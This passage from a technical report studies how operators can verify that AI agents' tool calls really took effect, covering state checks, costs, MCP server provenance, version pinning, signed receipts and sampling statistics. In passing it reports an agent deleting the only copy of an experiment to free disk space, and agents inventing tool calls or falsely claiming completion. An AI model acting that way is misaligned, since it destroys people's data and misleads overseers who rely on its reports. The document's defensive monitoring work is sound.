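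*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a state check on every call. Its program, EffectMatch, runs a database command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. EffectMatch lists everything the command changed, compares the list with the changes the application approved, and keeps the result only if the two match. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid and a hidden database rule also creates a notification, so EffectMatch undoes both. In 12 simulated business tasks with deliberately added faults, it rejected all 117 wrong results and kept all 36 fault-free ones. A simpler method, which undid changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results.

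Even when every effect is checked, each check may not read everything it should. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for wrong side effects, such as repeated writes, that the checkers of two agent benchmarks miss. Similarly, in the ToolSandbox test, the policy of checking everything allowed harm because it accepted weak confirmations.

### Computing time

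A check written in ordinary code takes very little time. EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds to simulated business tasks. The tasks had taken less than a millisecond, so they took about four times as long with the check. With a PostgreSQL database, confirming that no change could go unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. These measurements exclude model calls and delays at remote services. EffectMatch locks the tables it compares until the transaction ends, so colleagues working in a busy ledger might have to wait to save their edits.

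Checking with a language model is far slower. *StateMirror* (2026) compares a coding agent's proposed action with the actual workspace before the action runs. The comparison took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, though one action in twenty took about 0.3 seconds or longer. Language models took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action for the same check and used 1,900 to 19,200 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill). At 14.5 seconds each, checking the 1.6 million calls that Snap's employees and its agent make in a week would require about 38 language models running around the clock.

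Other studies also found that model-based verification can greatly increase response time, cost and token use. According to *Sherlock* (2025), applying one verifier to one output can multiply the response time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a model compare every proposed action with the company's policy, which multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. After the verifier blocked an action, the agent completed the task in at most 21% of runs. However, in *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026), verification raised token use per run on every benchmark but lowered the tokens used per solved task on the harder AppWorld tasks, because the agent solved more of them.

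*SWE-VERIFIER*, published in October 2026, compares different amounts of verification on the same 500 coding tasks:

| Steps verified | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Closing steps only (4%) | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Every fifth step (21%) | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Every step | 76.0% | 2.32 |

The procedure verifies the agent's choice of action. At a verified step, the agent proposes up to five alternatives, and a model picks one before anything runs. The procedure never compares a tool's reply with the tool's actual effect. The differences in success are also small enough to be chance, since each result with verification comes from a single run of the 500 tasks. The difference in cost is much clearer, although the 1.29 figure leaves out the cost of recognizing which steps are closing steps. A small model trained to choose when to verify did better,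 with 77.2% of tasks solved at 1.09 times the baseline cost, excluding the cost of the small model itself.

More verification sometimes made the results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the success rate was 72.3% when one version of the trained verifier intervened in about 0.5% of steps and 67.2% when it intervened in every step. A verifier that makes mistakes can replace a good action with a worse one. A state check doesn't choose actions, so it can cause this problem only if the agent acts on a false alarm.

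VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues' system, verifies a whole run after the agent has finished, using tens of tool and model calls per pass. In its first Android tests, where it could inspect the device, it used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run. When it had only a recording, it used 150,000 to 378,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to filtering training data than to interactive use. No one seems to have published measurements of the resources that single state checks use on live business tools, and EffectMatch's local measurements are the closest substitute.

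### Waiting and rate limits

A check on a remote service takes longer because the update may not be visible yet. AWS advises customers to confirm that a new resource exists before changing it, and to repeat the read with waits that grow from a couple of seconds to a few minutes. AWS's *instance-exists* describes a ready-made command that checks for a new virtual server every five seconds and stops after 40 failed reads, which takes more than three minutes. Most checks would end much sooner, but if the server was never created, the command always makes all 40 reads.

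Those reads count towards the service's rate limits, which cap how often a program may call it. Under Slack's *Rate limits*, an app can post about one message per second in a channel, or 60 a minute. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) restricts new installations of commercial apps outside its marketplace to one read of the message history per minute, with at most 15 messages. An app under that restriction could check at most a quarter of what it posts at full speed. A company's own internal app can make at least 50 reads a minute and get up to 1,000 messages in each, so one read could cover a quarter of an hour of posting. The limit matters much less if the program checks many messages in one read.

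### Access, upkeep and people's time

Slack introduced the lower limit to stop unvetted apps from copying data in bulk, and a checking program raises the same concern. To confirm that one reminder arrived, it may need permission to read everything colleagues wrote in that channel. VeriCUA's Android tests used root access, which opens the stored data of every app on the device. Anyone who broke into a program with such access could read all that data. For the ledger, the operator can reduce the risk by giving the program an account that can read only invoice numbers and amounts, but many outside services don't offer permissions that narrow.

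Engineers also have to write the postconditions for each task. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a program can't infer them from the call alone, because they depend on knowledge of the business. If 500 of Snap's 1,100 tools change something and each postcondition takes half a day to write and test, the first version takes 250 working days. After that, a check can break whenever a vendor renames a field.

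Checks can contain bugs too. In Khurdi's before-and-after comparisons, the software that ran the queries silently returned at most 100 rows unless a query set its own limit, so a supposedly complete copy of a large table could have left out most of it. The fix was to set a large limit explicitly and confirm that the number of rows stayed below it.

Letting a model write the checks saves work but makes them less reliable. In tests by Sun and colleagues, scripts that a model wrote for each task accepted 26% of failed runs on desktop tasks and 22% on scientific tasks. Some scripts checked the wrong place. VeriCUA, which inspects the application before it writes its checks, accepted 14% and 5%. It also left 18% to 30% of runs undecided, depending on the test environment. In an accounts department, a person might have to review those.

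False alarms also take up people's time. If agents make 100,000 changes a week and the checks raise a false alarm for 0.2% of them, staff have 200 to look at. At five minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work a week.

### Covering every change with fewer checks

An operator can cover every change without checking after each call, for example by comparing the system with the expected result once at the end of the task, as Pysklo and colleagues do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar comparison for 507 business cases, such as retail returns and insurance claims. The comparison finds duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones, whichever sequence of calls the agent used.

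However, the agent may have acted on an error long before the task ends. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. A full comparison at the end would reveal the deletion but couldn't bring the data back. It would also miss changes that cancel out, such as marking an invoice as paid and then as unpaid. A count of writes would reveal those changes. In AppWorld, each table has a counter that grows with every row added, changed or removed, so it also reveals a repeated payment, though not a wrong amount.

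A change feed, such as Stripe's webhook events, is faster. A program keeps a list of logged successes and crosses each one off when the matching message arrives. Wrong amounts show up within seconds, without any extra reads. A change that never happened shows up only when a deadline passes without a message. Messages can also go missing. Slack, for example, delivers at most about 30,000 events per app and workspace in an hour and sends a notice when it reaches the limit. An unmatched success therefore doesn't prove that the log is wrong, but it is a reason to read the system.

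Nightly reconciliation is the slowest of these methods and usually the simplest. For the ledger it could work like this:

1. A program takes the day's logged successes and works out the amount each invoice should now have. If an invoice changed twice, the later amount counts.
2. It exports the day's changes and the current amounts from the ledger in one batch.
3. It matches the two lists by invoice number and reports wrong amounts, missing changes and changes that nobody logged.

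Checking effects in bulk, after delayed updates have normally arrived, raises few false alarms, and one export can replace thousands of separate reads. For very large databases, *IBLTs Measure Before They Decode* (2026) describes a method that avoids sending all the rows. Each side reduces its records to short fingerprints and combines them into a compact summary. When the program compares the summaries, matching records cancel out and only the differences remain. If the summary is too small for the number of differences, the program builds a larger one from the same fingerprints without reading the table again.

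With daily reconciliation, an error can stay in the ledger for up to a day, and the program won't detect a wrong amount that someone overwrites before the next run. But when payment is still days away, the next batch is early enough. It covers every correction, so the operator doesn't have to choose between checking all of them immediately and checking only some. This works only if the batch runs, and somebody acts on its results, before the harm occurs.

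Operators can often arrange the work to meet that condition. For example, they can schedule all payments for after the reconciliation instead of letting the agent pay a supplier as soon as the log shows a corrected invoice. A supplier that gives 30 days' credit is unlikely to notice the delay. Customer emails are harder to handle this way. If a nightly batch of checks finds that a reminder was never sent, staff can send it a day late, but they can't take back one that was sent twice.

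## What does a tool's origin say about its reports?

Nightly reconciliation is enough for an invoice that nobody will pay for a month. For faster decisions, the operator needs an estimate of p, the divergence rate, but a newly installed tool server has no past state checks to base one on. The operator knows something about the server's provenance: who wrote it, who runs it, which version is running, and who can change it without notice. These facts make some causes of divergence more likely than others, so they are a reasonable basis for a first estimate, though they don't establish whether a particular response such as "Invoice INV-2207 updated." is true.

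### What the operator can learn from a server's origin

An operator who knows who wrote a tool knows whom to ask when it breaks, and whether that person probably understands the ledger's interface, but not whether the code works. For example, the people-search service that dropped a badly written company-size filter was the vendor's own product. Names can also mislead, as when somebody published a package that imitated an email company's server.

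A tool's popularity is a poor substitute for knowing who wrote it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers in MCP's official public registry for security weaknesses. A server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of weaknesses. Among servers of similar size and age, the more popular ones had fewer weaknesses, but the visible characteristics together explained little of the variation. The study measured weaknesses such as accepting connections without a login, not false replies, but its results give no reason to treat stars as a sign of careful programming.

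The company's staff can see only the replies from a server that another company runs. If their own company runs the server, they can also read its logs, including the database's response, which never reaches the gateway, and find out whether the server writes to the real ledger or to a test copy.

A large company's server and an amateur's may share the same faults if both are built with the same software kit. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 32 gaps where MCP's official kits for Python and TypeScript fail to enforce a rule in the specification. They tested 32 public servers from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted malformed web addresses during the opening handshake. The servers were stricter with requests for data, where 15 of the 21 that supported the request rejected a malformed address. These gaps don't by themselves make a logged success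 false.

### Four kinds of server

No one seems to have measured divergence rates by server type, so the last column of this table is based on how each fault arises.

| Server | What the operator can see and control | Likelier causes of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| In-house server | Code, settings and releases | Ordinary bugs, such as a fixed success message, a connection to the test ledger or a missing version check |
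| Vendor's official server, run by the vendor | Address, tool definitions and replies, perhaps with a contract | Jobs accepted but not finished, delayed visibility, ignored filters, unannounced changes |
| Community package, run by the company | Code and version | Outdated calls to the vendor's interface, errors inside successful replies, partial success, extra effects, a malicious update |
| Unknown remote server | Address, tool definitions and replies | All of these, and deliberate deception |

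An in-house server isn't necessarily more accurate than a vendor's. It may have only ten users to report errors, while the vendor's has thousands. But the company can repair its own server. If the code returns "Invoice INV-2207 updated." without checking the database's row count, a programmer can fix that in an afternoon.

A vendor knows its own system and would lose customers if it were caught falsifying replies, so it is unlikely to deceive them. But it can change the server at any time, and customers may learn of the change only when something fails. When the vendor renames a field, a community package keeps using the old name until someone updates it, and a service that ignores unknown fields will still report success.

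The party that writes a server may not be the one that runs it. A well-known community package hosted by a stranger belongs in the last row of the table, because the operator can't confirm that the published code is what runs. A vendor's package running on the company's own machines gives the operator about as much control as a community package does.

### How often descriptions differ from the code

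The largest body of evidence on published servers concerns their descriptions. An agent chooses a tool by its description and normally can't see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers.

Their detector, DCIChecker, works as follows:

1. A program finds each tool in the source code. It collects the description, the tool's main function, the helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests or file deletions.
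2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives this material with two separate prompts. One asks whether the description and the code are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent.
3. If both prompts produce the same label, the program accepts it. Otherwise a third prompt gives the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a decision.

The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. On real tools that people had checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second prompt found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false.

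To validate the full method, two researchers independently examined 200 tools that the detector had flagged and 200 that it had not, and a third researcher settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the unflagged ones had inconsistencies. The detector was therefore right about 96.00% of the tools it flagged (precision) and caught 97.46% of the inconsistent tools in the sample (recall).

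The recall figure is too high for the whole collection, because the detector flagged half of the sample but only 11% of the tools it examined. If 2.5% of the 15,123 unflagged tools are also inconsistent, the detector missed about 380, and its recall is closer to 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases, but the study's totals are probably somewhat low.

The detector flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no usable description. Of the servers, 775 (35.00%) had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault, at 35.40% of cases, was a description of something the code didn't do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.5% of all tools.

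One tool submitted orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order at a confirmation prompt, but the code sent the order straight to the exchange. Another tool, meant to convert a "local PDF file" to text, uploaded the file to an outside service. An accounts department might use such a tool for supplier contracts without knowing that it sends them outside the company.

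The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of all servers but had 60.30% of the cases. Size may explain part of this, since a server with fifty tools has more descriptions that could be wrong than a server with two. But the counts also imply that 45% of the servers with at least one inconsistent tool had two or more, so a single mismatch is a good reason to read the rest of that server's code.

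None of these percentages is a divergence rate. Shi and colleagues read the code without running it and compared it with the tools' descriptions, not with logged responses or effects. The trading tool may report every order accurately, so its divergence rate could be zero even though the missing confirmation step could be expensive. A tool with a perfect description can still reply before the database has saved anything. The study also counts each tool once, whereas p is a share of calls and depends on which tools agents use.

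The results suggest that extra effects are common enough in published servers that checking the invoice row alone is not sufficient. They also suggest making a separate starting estimate of p for each server instead of using one rate for all community packages. But origin is too crude a guide for close decisions. With few false alarms, the check in the earlier cost example breaks even at a p of 0.15%, and nobody can tell from an author's name whether p is 0.1% or 0.3%.

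### Which version is running?

Reading a server's code helps only if the server keeps running that same code. With version pinning, the operator approves one exact version and installs no other. A stricter form also records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so if someone alters the file but keeps the version number, the hash won't match. Pinning works well for packages on the company's own machines, provided the pins also cover the libraries each package uses.

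Even then, a tool's behaviour can change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, pinned 16 public servers to exact versions and recorded the responses of 59 tools, all of which only read data. They repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation, although every server still had the same version number:

- Three weather tools returned new weather, as they should.
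- A tool that recommends AWS documentation drifted until its answers no longer resembled the original ones, apparently because the service behind it had changed.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because the pins didn't cover one of the libraries.

None of these changes was malicious or involved a false report of success. But the same routes could affect a ledger tool. If the ledger's vendor starts queuing updates, a pinned package that used to report changes once they were finished will report them before they are finished.

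The operator has no file to pin for a remote server. Instead, the gateway can save the server's address and an approved copy of each tool's name, description and input format, and block any tool whose definition changes. The operator has to set this up because MCP clients don't alert users to such changes, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems. Even if a tool's definition stays the same, the code behind it can change. The version number a remote server reports and any labels that mark its tools as harmless are only claims by whoever runs the server.

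The registry doesn't help much either, because it keeps no record of tool definitions. Kraishan compared versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. In 51.1% of them, the description, the packages or the remote address had changed. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or the destination changed but the names didn't. For most of these servers, only the description changed. But 370 kept the same name while their remote address moved to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify installed clients when this happens. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

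The 51.1% excludes servers with a single version. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, 21% changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and similarly found that three quarters of the entries never changed and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Neither study observed what the tools did.

Tools change more than registry entries do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers had modified or retired 54.6% of an initial set of tools by the latest versions. In the same study, the share of working remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A dead server is inconvenient, but its errors appear in the log.

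Chen and colleagues propose a program that can detect silent changes to a server. It saves a set of responses when the operator approves the server, later repeats some or all of the same requests, and compares the answers. In one test, they secretly replaced servers with ones that returned wrong values. An agent received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the program and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose altered behaviour wasn't triggered by any of the repeated requests.

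This method compares a tool's new responses with its old ones and doesn't check what the tool actually did, so a ledger server that kept returning "updated" after its writes had begun to fail would pass. Tools that change data also need a test environment, since repeating an invoice correction in the real ledger would alter the books.

### Signed replies and receipts

Suppose the operator also wants proof of what the server reported. The server can sign its replies:

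1. It combines the request, the reply and the time, and computes a hash of them.
2. It uses a private key, which nobody else should have, to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key and stores it with the reply.
4. If anyone later edits the logged reply, its hash changes and the signature no longer fits.

A signed reply is useful in a dispute because the vendor can't easily deny having reported that it changed INV-2207. The signature shows which key produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. But it doesn't verify the ledger's state, so if the ledger rolls the change back, the reply is false even though its signature is still valid.

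*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes the same point formally. A verifier that can't repeat a computation can't tell a wrong output from the right one when both have valid signatures. It can easily repeat a calculation, but it can't repeat a payment without paying the supplier twice.

Tool receipts apply signatures to a different problem, the agent's account of its own work. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, published in March, describes a system called NabaOS in which the software around the model signs a receipt for every tool call:

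1. The user makes a request, such as "Check my email for messages from Alice".
2. The software calls the tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. It signs the receipt with a secret key.
3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number, but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, a direct tool result or an inference, with the number of the receipt that supports it.
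5. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an invented or distorted claim. The system detected 91% of these claims, raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. It found 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 78.4% of invented sources. The 91% may be a little high, because the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The published signature formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu describes the count as protected. A careful implementation would sign those fields too.

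The receipts are good at exposing an agent that invents a tool call, but Basu states that a tool's wrong output still gets a valid receipt. Answers marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. For the invoice, the program would confirm only that the agent repeated "updated" accurately. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a newer design that adds public-key signatures, a tamper-evident log, and separate fields for whether a call ran and whether it succeeded, though the success field is still only as reliable as the information used to fill it.

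How much a receipt proves about the effect therefore depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a design in which the service that receives the agent's call performs the action and then writes the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that makes later alterations detectable. This is meant to stop an agent or its operator from forging the record of what the agent did. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, not counting the network.

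Such a receipt is just a better-protected copy of the reply if the tool server signs it. But if the bank signs it after booking the payment, it comes from the system of record and is nearly as good as asking the bank directly. Figuera acknowledges that a dishonest service could still sign false receipts and that no service had adopted the scheme as of May 2026.

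## How can spot checks estimate how often reports are wrong?

A server's origin gives only a rough idea of its divergence rate p. To estimate p, the operator can check the system for a random sample of logged successes and count the mismatches. Pollsters and factory inspectors have used the same statistics for decades. Tool calls add two difficulties. Mismatches are probably rare, so a sample of a few hundred calls may contain none, and the check itself may be wrong about as often as the tool server is.

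### Drawing the sample

The operator first has to decide which calls the rate should describe. Li and colleagues chose not to ask how often commercial services fail silently, because the answer would depend largely on which services they happened to sample. A single rate for a whole company has the same weakness, since it rises whenever agents use a bad server more often. A useful rate covers one server, one tool and one version over a fixed period, such as all successes logged for `update_invoice` in version 2.3 during November. The procedure is then:

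1. The gateway lists the logged successes of calls that change something. A long job counts only once it has ended without an error.
2. The gateway selects calls at random, after their responses are in the log.
3. A program waits a set time, so that slow updates can arrive.
4. The program reads the system without going through the tool server and compares the reading with the postcondition.
5. It records a match, a mismatch or "unknown", along with the call's identifier, the time of the reading and the call's chance of selection.

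Checking every hundredth call can give a misleading estimate because the sample isn't random. If a nightly job sends reminders in batches of 100 and the last one in each batch always fails, checking every hundredth reminder would find either all the failures or none. Instead, the gateway can combine each call's trace identifier with a secret key, turn the result into a number between 0 and 1, and select the call if the number is below 0.01. This picks about 1% of calls, and the server can't predict which. An auditor with the key can later confirm that nobody left out a selected call.

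The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) tells inspectors to pick items at random, without regard to their quality. It also says that each batch, or lot, should as far as possible contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. By that standard, responses from a new version of a tool server belong in a new lot.

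Logged errors need a separate sample, because a call can take effect even when its response is lost. Suppose the log holds 4,000 errors and the operator checks 200 of them at random. If 14 of those calls took effect, then about 7% of all the logged errors, or 280 calls, did too. These calls don't count towards p.

### Three mismatches in 600 checks

Suppose 600 spot checks of `update_invoice` find 3 mismatches. The best single estimate of p is 3/600, or 0.5%. Another 600 checks could easily find one mismatch or six, so the estimate needs a range. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Here the interval is about 0.1% to 1.5%.

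The common textbook formula gives a worse answer:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5% ± 0.56%

For three mismatches in 600 checks, the normal-approximation interval has a negative lower end, which is impossible for a rate, and an upper end that is too low. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval works better for rare events, and Khurdi uses it for damage done by agents. Its upper end is the rate at which 600 checks would find three or fewer mismatches only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which they would find three or more only 2.5% of the time.

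In the earlier example with few false alarms, checking every call broke even at a p of 0.15%. That value lies inside the interval, so 600 checks are too few to show whether checking every call is worthwhile. Five mismatches in 1,000 checks would give the same estimate of 0.5%, but the lower end of the interval would be 0.16%, just above the break-even point. The operator should still fix the number of checks in advance, because adding checks until the interval lies entirely above 0.15% raises the chance of getting that result by luck well above 2.5%.

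### No mismatches at all

If 600 checks find no mismatch, the rate may still not be zero. With a true rate of p, the chance that n checks all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 600 checks find no wrong reports, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description. When a sample contains no matches, the service similarly returns an estimate of zero with an upper limit, so that the screen can show "fewer than" some number.

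| Checks, all matching | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The table also shows how many checks an operator needs to find a fault of a given frequency. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 0.1% of calls, the operator needs about 3,000 checks. Two thousand clean checks would be enough to put p below the break-even rate of 0.15%, and at $0.01 each they would cost $20. This is cheap for a busy tool, but for a tool that agents use 50 times a month, 2,000 checks would take more than three years even if the operator checked every call.

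A single clean test is very weak evidence. Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task in which an agent sometimes did damage, and a single run of one of these was still clean 80% of the time.

The 3/n bound also covers only mismatches that the check can detect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, so the absence of flags gave no information about wrong carts or unconfirmed orders. If a check catches a share s of mismatches, the bound becomes 3/(n·s). If s is 0.2, 600 clean checks show only that p is probably below 2.5%.

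### Uneven sampling needs weights

An operator may reasonably want to check sensitive calls, such as changes to bank details, more often than routine ones. The estimate then has to make up for the uneven sampling. Suppose a month's calls look like this:

| Kind of write | Logged successes | Checks | Mismatches | Rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

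Each rate should count in proportion to the number of calls it stands for:

p = 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.92%

That is about 92 false successes in the month, 90 of them routine. Pooling the checks gives 4/800, or 0.5%, which is too low because sensitive calls made up a tenth of the traffic but more than 60% of the checks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the routine calls, whose interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so more routine checks would improve the overall estimate most. The separate rates are more useful than the average for deciding which calls to check.

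Checking only suspicious calls is an extreme case of uneven sampling. Suppose a program that reads the log flags 100 of these 10,000 calls, and 40 of the flagged calls are false successes. Checking only the flagged calls gives a false-success rate of 40%, which is far too high. Dividing the 40 by all 10,000 calls gives 0.4%, which is too low because it assumes that the program missed nothing.

Checking a random sample of the other 9,900 calls corrects this. If 500 checks find 3 mismatches, each of the 3 gets a weight of 9,900/500 = 19.8, and the estimated mismatch rate is (40 + 3 × 19.8)/10,000, or 0.99%. The weight is one divided by the call's chance of selection, so the program has to record that chance.

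*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a program that uses everything it has learned so far to help pick each item to check, while leaving every remaining item some chance of selection. With the right weights, the estimate stays unbiased. But the method was less reliable for rare events in one of the paper's eight datasets, a collection of card payments in which only 223 of 142,404, about 0.15%, were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the payments checked, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform random sampling.

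Wu and colleagues suspect that their prediction model was part of the problem. It gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the program seldom picked them. Samples that missed them gave estimates of the fraud rate and its uncertainty that were too low. A divergence rate may well be about as low as this fraud rate, so plain random sampling within each kind of call is the safer default.

### Outages and unknown results

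The usual confidence interval is valid for a given month if the gateway picked individual calls at random from the whole month, even if a stuck mail queue caused all of that month's false successes in one afternoon. The interval is too narrow as a forecast for the next month, which may have no outages or several.

It is also too narrow if the program checks calls in batches, say 10 calls at each of 60 random moments. When one reminder in a batch fails because of an outage, the others probably fail too, so the 600 checks hold less information than 600 separate ones. A standard formula for survey samples gives the number of separate checks they are worth:

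n_eff = n / (1 + (b − 1)·ρ)

Here b is the batch size and ρ measures how much more alike results within a batch are than results in general. Khurdi measured a ρ of 0.21 for damage in repeated runs of the same task. With ρ at 0.2 and batches of 10, 600 checks give about as much information as 214 independent ones. If 3 of the 600 checks show a mismatch, the upper end of the interval is roughly 2.7% instead of 1.5%.

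The effect can be larger. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) built a detector for answers that an AI agent gives about a datasheet without properly reading it. The detector raised no false alarms on 207 good answers, so the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 1.4%. But the answers came from repeated runs of three models on the same 25 facts. Counting each fact-model pair once raises the limit to 4.0%, and counting each fact once raises it to about 11%.

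One practical remedy is to resample whole days. A program draws days at random from the month, allowing repeats, until it has as many days as the month had, then recalculates the mismatch rate. It repeats the whole process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples scientific papers in the same way. The method needs mismatches on several different days, because one bad day is too little data to estimate how often bad days occur.

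Unknown results often come from the same outages as missing writes. If the ledger is down when the program tries to read it, writes may have gone missing around the same time, so leaving out the unknowns could make the server look better than it is. It is safer to calculate the mismatch rate twice, counting every unknown first as a match and then as a mismatch. If 600 checks give 588 matches, 3 mismatches and 9 unknowns, the rate in the sample is 3/600 (0.5%) the first way and 12/600 (2.0%) the second. With sampling error added, the range is 0.1% to 3.5%. Khurdi similarly reports an upper bound that counts runs ending in an error as damage, even when they had changed nothing.

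In this example, the nine unknowns widen the range more than chance does, so the operator would narrow it more by rereading those nine invoices than by sampling new ones.

### When the check itself is wrong

A state check can miss a divergence or report one that isn't there, and *Done Is Not Correct* documents both errors. Regrading 519 stored attempts at 3D designs turned 18 passes into failures, which exposed 17 false claims of completion that the original checks had missed, more than a third of the total. In a blind review, an expert overturned 4 of 62 verdicts, excluding one ambiguous task. All 4 were failures that should have been passes.

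If the operator knows how often the check errs, a formula from medical screening can correct the estimate. Let m be the share of checks that report a mismatch. As before, s is the share of divergences that the check catches (its sensitivity) and f is its false-alarm rate (one minus its specificity). The reported mismatches are caught divergences plus false alarms:

m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

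p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' work. Suppose 1.5% of checks report a mismatch, s is 95% and f is 1% (a specificity of 99%). Then p is 0.005/0.94, or about 0.5%, and about two-thirds of the reported mismatches are false alarms.

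The result depends heavily on f. If f is really 0.5%, p is 1.06%, and if f is 1.5%, p is zero. An error in s matters far less, since lowering s to 80% only raises p from 0.53% to 0.63%. When m is smaller than f, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, but the true rate may still be positive and too small to distinguish from the check's errors. The formula also becomes unstable when s is close to f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the check then flags right and wrong calls at almost the same rate.

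Measuring a small f takes many trials on calls known to be correct. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) estimates a check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2) after n correct examples without an alarm. A hundred examples give an estimate of about 1%, and about a thousand give 0.1%.

For the ledger, it is easier to have a clerk look into every reported mismatch. At a rate of 1.5%, 600 checks produce 9 reported mismatches. If 6 of those are false alarms, the 3 real ones are 0.5% of the checks, the same figure as before. The operator can then ignore f and only has to divide by s.

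To estimate s, staff can plant wrong amounts in a test ledger and count how many the check finds. The result holds only for faults like the planted ones. Ye and Lin's detector found all 50 of its planted faults, but they warn that the test's design guaranteed this, because each fault withheld exactly the tools whose absence the detector looks for.

### Combining a cheap detector with real checks

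A program that reads only the log can scan every call at almost no cost, but it makes mistakes. State checks are more reliable, but the operator can afford only some of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The detector's flag rate over the whole log serves as a first estimate, and the checked sample shows how far off the detector is:

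p = flag rate in the whole log − (flag rate in the sample − mismatch rate in the sample)

Suppose the detector flags 800 of 100,000 logged successes, or 0.80%. The operator checks 2,000 of these calls at random and finds 12 mismatches, or 0.60%. The detector had flagged 13 calls in this sample, or 0.65%, and 10 of those were real mismatches. Its flag rate in the sample is therefore 0.05 percentage points higher than the mismatch rate. Subtracting this difference from 0.80% gives a combined estimate of 0.75%.

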